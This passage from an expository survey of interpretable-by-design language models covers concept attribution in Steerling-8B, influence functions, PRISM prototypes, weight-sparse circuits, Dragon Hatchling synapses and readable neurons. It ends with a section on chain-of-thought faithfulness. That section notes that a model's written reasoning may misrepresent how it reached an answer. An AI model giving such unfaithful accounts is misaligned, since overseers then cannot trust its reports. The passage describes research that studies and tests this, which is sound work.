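Outside evidence is scarce. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) describes an engineer's hands-on trial of Steerling-8B and its steering controls on a small Nvidia computer. The clinical study by Basu and colleagues was a more demanding test, and the model missed most of the urgent cases. They also tried to fix those errors by steering the model's concepts. This corrected some missed cases but made many correct answers wrong, and it did no better than random changes. The study shows that a concept can have a suitable name and still be a poor means of changing a decision.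 However, it covers only one difficult medical task and an early base model, so it doesn't show that concept steering fails in general.

### From the prompt to the concepts

The validity condition matters most when asking which words in the prompt affected the output. Researchers testing an ordinary model often replace a word with zeros or a padding token, but the model has not been trained to treat either as missing information. The model's output may then reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the word was.

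Steerling-8B's mask token avoids this problem because the model was trained on masked words throughout. During instruction tuning, the developers masked words in the user's messages as well as in the answers, although they trained the model to fill in only the answers. LLaDA's developers masked words only in the answers. Because of the extra masking, prompts with missing words still resemble Steerling-8B's training data.

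Masking a word leaves its position in place, and the model can infer what was there. If the riddle is familiar from training, the model may infer "boot" from "the country shaped like a", and the logit of "Rome" may hardly fall. The test therefore measures what a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies. In "The capital of Italy, the country shaped like a boot, is", masking either "Italy" or "boot" might make little difference because the other is still there. Each word would then get a low score, even though masking both together would have a large effect.

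In practice, Steerling-8B's input attribution doesn't simply mask each word and compare. It uses Integrated Gradients, moving from the embedding of the mask token to that of the actual word in *S* small steps:

score = average over the steps of (word embedding − mask embedding) · gradient of the logit

Adding up the small changes along the path captures an effect that a single gradient would miss where the logit has levelled off. Only the two ends of the path are states the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues say the whole path stays within such states. In training, a position holds either a word or a mask, never a vector between them. The mask is still a better starting point than zeros. Madsen and colleagues don't report how closely the scores match the effect of masking each word, which would be a straightforward check.

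Neither input attribution, which starts from the prompt, nor concept attribution, which starts from the hidden state after the last layer, explains the 32 transformer layers in between. A researcher could mask "boot" and measure the fall in the activation of "Italy" rather than in the logit of "Rome". A fall would show that the word helped to activate the concept, but not what the layers did.

This gap matters when different computations lead to the same concept. The model might activate "law" because the prompt mentions a contract, or because earlier layers have computed that the user wants to hear a legal-sounding answer. In both cases, "law" could contribute 1.80 to the final logit.

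## Tracing outputs to training examples

Concept attribution also doesn't show which training examples taught the model to make a prediction. Suppose Steerling-8B predicts that a striker's contract dispute will end in "court", and a search of its training data finds a news report about a goalkeeper who sued a club over wages. The report might simply resemble the output. Anyone can check that by reading both, and it could be true of a text the model never saw. The model might also represent the two texts with similar hidden states. Or the report might have influenced the output, so that "court" would have been less probable if the developers had retrained the model without it.

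A training example that closely matches an output didn't necessarily influence it, since the training data may contain thousands of similar stories. A collection of divorce cases might have done more to teach the model that disputes end in court, though it has nothing to do with football. Developers who want to correct a false claim by deleting its source need to know which examples influenced the output.

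### Estimating influence without retraining

The direct way to test whether a training example affected an output is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This takes at least one training run per example. Training also involves randomness, such as in the order of the data, so a fair test would average several runs with the example and several without it.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes them as estimates of how a prediction or loss would change if training gave an example more weight or left it out. The usual formula is

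influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g(example) is the gradient of the example's loss, a list of how much that loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and g(output) is the same list for the output. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training harder on the example tends to make the output more probable. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse accounts for the parameters moving further in directions where the loss is flatter.

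The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or more than 6 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 8 billion parameters, so developers have to approximate it. Small errors in the approximation can greatly change the computed influence when the curvature is low. In a model with a single parameter, gradients of 3 and 2 and a curvature of 4 give an influence of 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. Overestimating the curvature by 0.1 barely changes this result. If the true curvature is 0.1, the influence is 60, and the same error cuts it to 30. The condition number, which is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, sets the upper limit on how much such errors can grow, and it is very high in large networks.

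The formula also assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of language models. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget data, cites experiments in which influence estimates often failed to predict the effects of retraining and depended on details such as a network's depth and width, though it notes that later work has defended the method. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. An influence score is therefore a prediction about retraining that researchers still need to check.

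### How Steerling-8B finds similar passages

Madsen and colleagues consider the Hessian calculation intractable at their scale and search for similar passages instead. When Atlas's annotator labelled the training corpus, it also computed a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the roughly 11 billion chunks. The developers kept these vectors as an index.

To search it, a program splits the model's output into chunks, runs each one through Steerling-8B and averages the hidden states across its tokens. The average includes the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual, so two chunks can match because of something that no label describes. It also has 4,096 numbers and comes from a different model than the index, so the program can't compare the two directly. A small network with about 15 million parameters converts it. The developers trained this network to match the annotator's vector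 for the same text:

loss = 1 − cos(converted vector, annotator's vector)

This conversion weakens the claim that the search reveals what Steerling-8B itself treats as similar. If the network converted the vector perfectly, the result would point in exactly the direction the annotator would have given the text, and the search would return the same passages whichever model had written it. Madsen and colleagues say that retrieval scores are meaningful when they reflect the model's own representation, and that this is guaranteed when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the prediction. Here, the vectors for the indexed passages come from an encoder that plays no part in the prediction.

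The search is approximate because comparing a query with all 11 billion vectors would be slow and storing them in full would take about 45 terabytes. The developers compress each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, which reduces the index to 808 gigabytes. They also group the vectors into clusters, so the program searches only the few clusters closest to the query.

To measure what these shortcuts lose, they took 1,000 chunks from the index and used each one as a search query. The correct chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time (recall@10). This shows that the search can usually find a passage when given that same passage. It doesn't test whether the results for a new output are relevant, or whether removing them from training would have changed the output.

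Madsen and colleagues don't claim to measure influence, but one use they list for their method is checking whether a model is generalising from a company's fine-tuning data or falling back on what it learned in pretraining. Similarity can't show which the model is doing, because that depends on the training data's influence.

### Predictions built from prototypes

Guide Labs has also tried building the link to training data into the model. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) introduced a family of models that do this, and *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further. PRISM models predict with prototypes, learned vectors that each represent a group of similar contexts in the training data. Image classifiers had already used prototypes to give explanations of the form "this looks like that".

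PRISM keeps the ordinary autoregressive transformer and adds a layer just before *W*. The layer measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state *h* and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the highest few, such as 32 out of 16,384. These similarities are the activations *a*, and each one multiplies its own prototype *p*:

h = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + residual

logit(y) = a₁(p₁ · W(y)) + a₂(p₂ · W(y)) + … + residual · W(y)

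The sum is exact for the same reason as in Steerling-8B. Unlike Steerling-8B, PRISM uses the same vector to detect a pattern and to represent it. The activations can't be negative, so a prototype contributes only when the context resembles it, though it can still lower the logits of some tokens.

One model, trained on simple children's stories, was given an unfinished sentence about a broken object that "can be fixed with a little". It gave high probabilities to "help", "bit" and "love", among other words. A prototype for common phrases contributed most to "bit", one for practical action supported "help", and another supported "love" and "care".

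So far, the prototypes could be any vectors that help reconstruct *h*. Two clustering losses tie them to real text. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar token position in the training batch, and the other pulls each position towards its most similar prototype. Ley and colleagues don't force a prototype to equal a particular example, because a single context has only one observed next word, while a prototype has to support a range of next words.

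On the children's stories, in a model with 124 million parameters, the clustering losses raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest context from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the main prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

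Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well than training the whole model with them from the start. The closest-context similarity reached at most 0.47, and the prototypes supplied up to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% in the model trained with them. This is some of the better evidence that building an explanation into a model can achieve something that adding it later doesn't.

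Removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, which roughly halves the probability the model typically gives to the correct token. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by about 8, so the model's predictions depend much more on the prototypes than on the residual.

### What the prototypes cost

Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. They report that average accuracy on seven standard tests was either higher than that of matched ordinary models or within 2.5 percentage points of it. The matched comparisons all used 10 billion tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

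| Training data | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 44.2% | 42.9% | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 46.2% | 44.9% | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 47.4% | 45.2% | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 48.9% | 49.0% | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6B | 49.7% | 47.3% | 15.5 | 17.9 |

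PRISM's perplexity is between 5% and 15% higher in every row. Its disadvantage looks smaller when measured by accuracy, partly because models this small do little better than guessing on some of the tests. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, none of them scored above 53%.

PRISM matched the ordinary model in only one case, a later run with different settings, so the result isn't evidence that the gap closes as models grow. The longer runs included no ordinary model for comparison. On the Nemotron data, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. At 1.6 billion parameters, however, the prototypes add only 1.7% to the model's size and slow training by only about 3%.

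### From a prototype to training data

The simplest way to find training examples for a prototype is to scan the data once after training and save the contexts that activate each prototype most. When the model generates a token, a program finds the active prototypes and returns their saved contexts. This shows only which training samples the model represents similarly, although Ley and Adebayo presented it as showing which samples the model relies on. But unlike Steerling-8B's search, it compares contexts in the space from which the model predicts.

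The saved contexts are also a tiny sample. With 32 of 16,384 prototypes active at each position, the average prototype is active at about 20 million positions in 10 billion tokens of text, any of which could have helped to shape it.

A reader could easily mistake text that matches an output for the cause of that output. In one demonstration, Ley and colleagues trained a small controller to adjust the prototypes' contributions on multiple-choice questions. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the controller weakened a prototype for colour and light and strengthened others for electricity and heat. This changed the answer from "white light" to "heat". The program then retrieved a web page explaining that such bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. The page supports the new answer, but the model may have learned the fact elsewhere.

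Suppressing prototypes raises a similar problem. Ley and colleagues picked out 86 prototypes whose top tokens matched a list of sexual terms and subtracted their contributions during generation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while writing quality hardly changed. This is good evidence that the prototypes affect what the model writes. But Ley and colleagues go too far when they describe the edit as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the training data, because those texts also shaped the transformer, which the edit doesn't change.

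### Estimating influence through prototypes

Ley and colleagues also use the prototypes to make influence functions cheaper. They hold the transformer, *W*, the residual and the choice of active prototypes fixed, and ask how a training example would move the prototype vectors. At 1.6 billion parameters, this reduces the problem to 26 million numbers. A training position affects only the prototypes active there, pulling them towards the row of *W* for the word that actually came next. Its score for a given output is therefore a short sum:

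influence = sum over the position's active prototypes of (adjusted gradient for the output) · (gradient for the training position)

The adjustment is the multiplication by H⁻¹, and the clustering losses make it easier to approximate. For the reconstruction and clustering losses, Ley and colleagues prove that the Hessian has the form

H = ηG + B

where η is a constant, *G* records how strongly each pair of prototypes is active together, and *B* has a separate block for each prototype. Clustering adds only to *B*. As *B* comes to dominate, treating every prototype separately becomes a better approximation. In the children's-story models, strong clustering cut the condition number of the matrix linking the prototypes from about 62 million to 456. The proof doesn't cover the loss for predicting the next token, which is the main thing the model learns from.

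Each training position activates only a few prototypes, so a program can also store in advance which ones were active, how strongly, what word came next and a summary of the prediction. It can then score the training data without running the model on it again.

Ley and colleagues tested the method on the children's stories with a model of 124 million parameters and five varied contexts. Their main baseline was EK-FAC, an established approximation of the Hessian for the whole network. With stored records, the method was about 470 times as fast as EK-FAC on the same hardware. Nearly all of the gain came from storing the records, since the prototype method without them was only twice as fast as EK-FAC.

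The accuracy tests are less conclusive. The stored scores recovered about 80% of the stories that the full prototype calculation had ranked in the top 5%, but that calculation is a slower version of the same method. The rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's. The overlap was greater when the scores accounted for curvature, so it didn't come only from shared prototypes. Ley and colleagues also used random projections to compress EK-FAC's gradients to the same storage size, and this version recovered less than PRISM did.

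Agreement with EK-FAC is encouraging, but Ley and colleagues say that EK-FAC isn't ground truth. A stronger test would be to remove the highest-scoring stories, retrain the model several times and check whether its predictions change more than they do after removing random stories. Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step. Such studies would also show how much the method misses by holding the transformer fixed, since new training data can change which prototypes become active.

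### A prototype and a named concept

Suppose a model completes "The after-school club gives pupils a sense of" with "belonging". In an invented concept attribution, "education" might add 0.9 to the logit for "belonging" and "community" 1.4. This attribution is easy to read, but the words "a sense of" probably account for much of the prediction, and their influence isn't apparent from either concept's name.

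In PRISM, the closest training contexts to prototype 8630 include "which cultivates in each student a sense of", and the prototype favours the continuations "purpose", "belonging", "ownership" and "identity". These examples show that the prototype combines a stock phrase with a topic, which would be hard to guess from a short label.

The reader has to work out what the examples have in common, and more than one answer may fit. The prototype might respond to writing about education, or to "a sense of" in any text about people. To tell which, the reader would need to see contexts where it stays inactive, perhaps "a sense of smell" or a passage about schools without the phrase.

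Ley and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to name the prototypes. It names number 8630 "psychological concepts", which fits the predicted words but omits the phrase and the schools. Ley and colleagues treat the names as an aid to browsing. That seems right, particularly because Ley and Adebayo found that more than half of the prototypes in their 1.6-billion-parameter model dealt with grammar or parts of words.

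## Making the internal computation sparse enough to read

Steerling-8B's concepts and PRISM's prototypes don't explain what happens in the layers before them, which are hard to follow because almost everything in an ordinary transformer connects to everything else. In the largest GPT-2, each MLP neuron reads all 1,600 entries of the residual stream and writes to all 1,600. Tracing one neuron therefore means checking 3,200 weights, almost none of which are zero.

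Developers can train a network with far fewer connections, or one in which most neurons are inactive at any moment. Both approaches require training a new model, which is worthwhile only if people can't already read the internal computation of ordinary models.

### Training with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This sparsity discourages spreading a concept over many neurons, because each extra neuron needs connections that the model could use elsewhere.

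The models are similar in design to GPT-2 and were trained on Python code generated by GPT-4 models. After every update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with an ordinary dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. It also limits activations, though much less severely, by letting through one in four values at each point where a component reads or writes.

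Gao and colleagues left one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token. Like a transformer with no layers, the table only records which token tends to follow which. It is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

### Cutting out a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two ways to continue some Python code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

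To find the circuit for a task, a program attaches an on-off switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a place where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. A node that is switched off stays at its average value over the training text, whatever the input. The program then looks for the settings that minimise

task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on

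A switch is either on or off, so a tiny adjustment to its setting usually changes nothing and gives training no direction to move in. The program therefore treats the switch as a smooth curve when it calculates the adjustments. It ends with the smallest circuit it can find that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The researchers test whether the circuit is sufficient by switching off everything else and seeing whether the model can still do the task. They test whether it is necessary by switching off only the circuit. A circuit could be sufficient but not necessary if the model had a second route to the same answer. In the sparse models, the circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and removing them badly damaged performance.

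On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. The two models predict about equally well, so the difference in circuit size isn't just a result of the sparse model being worse at writing code.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. Gao and colleagues have not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

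### How one model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks depends on an attention head. At each position, a head computes a number or vector called a query, and each earlier position has a key and a value. The head multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. The keys therefore determine which positions' values the head copies.

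Two neurons in the first MLP prepare the information. One is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind, so it detects quotes. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one, so it indicates the type.

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the final token is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends to wherever the detector was active and copies the type from there. A positive result raises the logit of the double closing quotation mark, and a negative result raises the logit of the single one.

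For example, suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 5 and 20 other tokens have a key of 0. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or about 0.88. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have values of 0, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88. (These numbers are invented, but the real circuit works the same way.)

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone who started from the components, without a task in mind, would have to rule out another 32. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that those can be ruled out, but less hopeful about a circuit for counting brackets, where six channels have 283 connections.

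### An explanation that predicted mistakes

The bracket circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over the text so far, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. A high average indicates a nested list, which needs two closing brackets.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. If the model uses this circuit, it should therefore close a long enough nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole model, without removing anything, and found that it did. They could also make it close a flat list with too many brackets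 by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

The long lists fooled dense models of similar ability too. I find no better evidence in the work on sparse circuits than this, but

 it comes from one of only three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand. The explanation predicted errors that nobody had used to find it, which the pruning tests can't show.

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The remaining circuit, which they could only partly work out, tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that defined it, and a later head uses the name to look up that token. In harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

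The pruning tests are also fairly lenient. They freeze a node only at its average value, and a node that seems irrelevant there might matter at an extreme. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces the node's value with any value it takes on real text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet that standard.

### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. By comparison, the concept module in Steerling-8B accounts for roughly 3% of that model's operations. Weight-sparse models are inefficient because modern chips get their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never become as efficient as dense ones,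 and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a dense model that was already trained, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP component to convert the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises conversion errors. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's.

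A researcher can then edit a readable node in the sparse model and use the bridge to apply the edit to the dense model. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and shifted the sparse model's quote-type node towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the model more likely to end a line with a colon. These results show that the dense model responds to the translated directions, but not that it reaches its answers through the same circuit.

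Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix *M* of a finished model as the product of two sparse matrices:

M ≈ A × B

Each column of *A*, paired with the matching row of *B*, forms a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. At equal accuracy, circuits built from these units needed fewer connections than circuits from other methods to pass the same sufficiency and necessity tests. In the largest model Yan and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one MLP matrix. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in the smallest GPT-2, which required retraining the nonzero values.

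### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could capture when a weight matters across all of a model's training text.

Setting the weight to zero shows where in a sample of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for each token. One such function returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

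Two checks score each function. Recovery measures how much of the damage disappears when the weight is restored only where the function is true. The inverse check restores it only where the function is false:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on where true − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight on where false − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

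Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 10%. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 75% and the inverse is at most 25%. A function that is always true would pass both checks, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also require it to be true at no more than half of the tokens.

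They tested the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model that another researcher had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples:

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
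| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised their strict rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The paper's abstract reports a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, which doesn't match the strict results. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed.

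Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one barely changes the loss and leaves little for a description to explain. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

In the OpenAI model, one neuron seemed simply to detect numbers. Descriptions of its nine input weights showed that separate weights handled one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These descriptions give more detail than a label for the neuron would, but they cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The functions also use only a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't express a condition like "inside an open string", which the quotation circuit depends on.

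### The Dragon Hatchling

Dragon Hatchling (BDH), a language model from the company Pathway, limits neuron activity instead of connections. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Dragon Hatchling* as having a large population of neurons whose activations are never negative and mostly zero. They tested it at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters and report that it rivals transformers of GPT-2's design on language and translation tasks, given the same parameter count and data.

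The news site The Decoder reports that about 5% of the neurons are active. Kosowski and colleagues gave a model with 65,536 neurons a random eight-letter word and then repeated it. In one layer, 4.0% to 7.5% of the neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% once it became predictable.

BDH also stores its working memory differently. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. BDH keeps a table of connection strengths between neurons, which Kosowski and colleagues call synapses, and updates it as it reads. When neuron *i* is active in one layer and neuron *j* is active in the next, their synapse strengthens:

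change in synapse (i, j) = activity of i × activity of j

This follows an old idea about how the brain learns, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". The synapses change with every text, while the model's trained parameters stay fixed. If 5% of the neurons are active in each layer, only 0.25% of the possible synapses change at a given token, which makes it easier to see what the token added to memory. The efficient version of BDH stores the synapses in compressed form, so the researchers reconstruct individual ones to inspect them.

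In a model trained to translate speeches from the European Parliament, Kosowski and colleagues found a synapse that strengthened when the text mentioned a currency. It responded to "British Pound" and to the French "livre sterling". Another synapse responded to the names of countries.

The test of the currency synapse used 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies, all written by ChatGPT. Across all 2,500 pairings of a currency sentence with a politics sentence, the synapse was stronger for the currency sentence about 95% of the time. It is therefore quite selective between these two topics, but the test doesn't show whether it would also respond to sentences about prices or banks.

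The researchers found these synapses by searching the table for entries that separated sentences with a concept from sentences without it. One part of another BDH model has 8,192 neurons, which allows 67 million synapses. The chosen synapse did well enough on the ChatGPT sentences that chance is unlikely to explain the result. But a few readable entries in such a large table are weak evidence that the typical entry is readable. The researchers also did not change the synapse to see whether the translation changed, so the test, like a probe, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

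Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) claims much more than this evidence supports. It says that individual synapses in general encode concepts, and suggests that users could watch them to diagnose unsafe behaviour. Using them this way would require labels for a large share of the synapses, and evidence that editing those synapses changes the model's decisions as the labels predict.

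An experiment with merged models gives some indication of how separable BDH's parts are. Kosowski and colleagues trained one copy of a small translation model on French and another on Portuguese, then joined their neurons into a larger model without further training. The merged model translated both languages into English nearly as well as the separate copies did, but it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish when translating from English.

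### Ordinary neurons may already be readable

The case for these designs rests on the premise that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to read. Researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellows programme challenged that premise in October and November 2026.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron can do different things at each. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

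Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs because they started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

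The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for any token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence therefore comes from their strongest activations.

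They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text made the test fairly easy, because a vague description like "money" could pass even if the neuron responded only to euros.

In a harder test, the language model had to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, replacing its real values with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

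### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers usually label a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what it adds to the residual stream:

contribution = activation × the neuron's output vector

A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, and only its activation depends on the text. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about John the Evangelist. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention the name.

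Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read these output vectors. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This weakens the argument that a neuron that responds to several kinds of text must be unreadable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

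Together, these findings make it harder to justify spending 100 times as much computation on a sparse model just to get readable neurons.

### From readable neurons to a readable answer

A list of readable neurons can still be far too long to explain an answer. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

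| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Steerling-8B uses at most 160 concepts per token, but these cover only the model's last step, while the neurons cover every layer. Explaining a single prediction, such as why the model predicted "Rome" rather than "Milan", may also require far fewer neurons than preserving all of the model's predictions.

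The same post found that Goodfire's 7.8% sparsity figure omits Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When those neurons are counted, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

Neurons are also only part of the computation. In the OpenAI quotation circuit, two readable neurons recorded the presence and type of the opening mark, but an attention head carried that information to the end of the string, so reading the neurons alone would not show how the model used them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suspects that the residual stream, which connects these components, still represents more features than it has dimensions. If so, the signals passing between neurons could be unreadable even when the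 neurons themselves are readable.

We also can't always predict a combined effect by adding up the separate ones. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Because the vectors were trained to behave this way, they don't show how often a model's own activations do the same, but they do show that later layers can process a sum quite differently from its parts.

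Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. A reader could therefore recognise the ideas behind an answer and still not know how the model combined them. That combination depends on the connections between neurons, which weight-sparse training simplifies. In the two dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, at most 1.5% of individual weights had a reliable short description, but those models are far smaller than the ones whose neurons now seem readable.

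## Reasoning that can be watched as it unfolds

Knowing which ideas contributed to an answer doesn't show whether one of them led to another, such as whether the model answered "Rome" by first identifying the country as Italy or had memorised the boot riddle. To tell which, a person needs intermediate states that are readable and that the answer depends on. If a model writes "the country is Italy" before it writes "Rome", that sentence is readable, but the answer depends on it only if changing the sentence could change the answer.

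A model may write out a readable step that has no effect on its answer, or rely on a step that is a vector nobody can read.

### Reasoning written out as text

Most leading models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In an autoregressive model, each token the model writes becomes input for later passes through the network, so the text can influence the answer. A long calculation may depend on this text, because a single pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps.

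But the written reasoning need not describe the computation that produced the answer. The model may have computed "Rome" before writing the first word of reasoning, then written the steps that usually accompany such an answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that written reasoning can misrepresent what led to an answer. A researcher can check a single step by editing it. If replacing "Italy" with "France" changes the answer to "Paris", the model was using that step. If the answer stays "Rome", the model either wasn't using the step or corrected the mistake.

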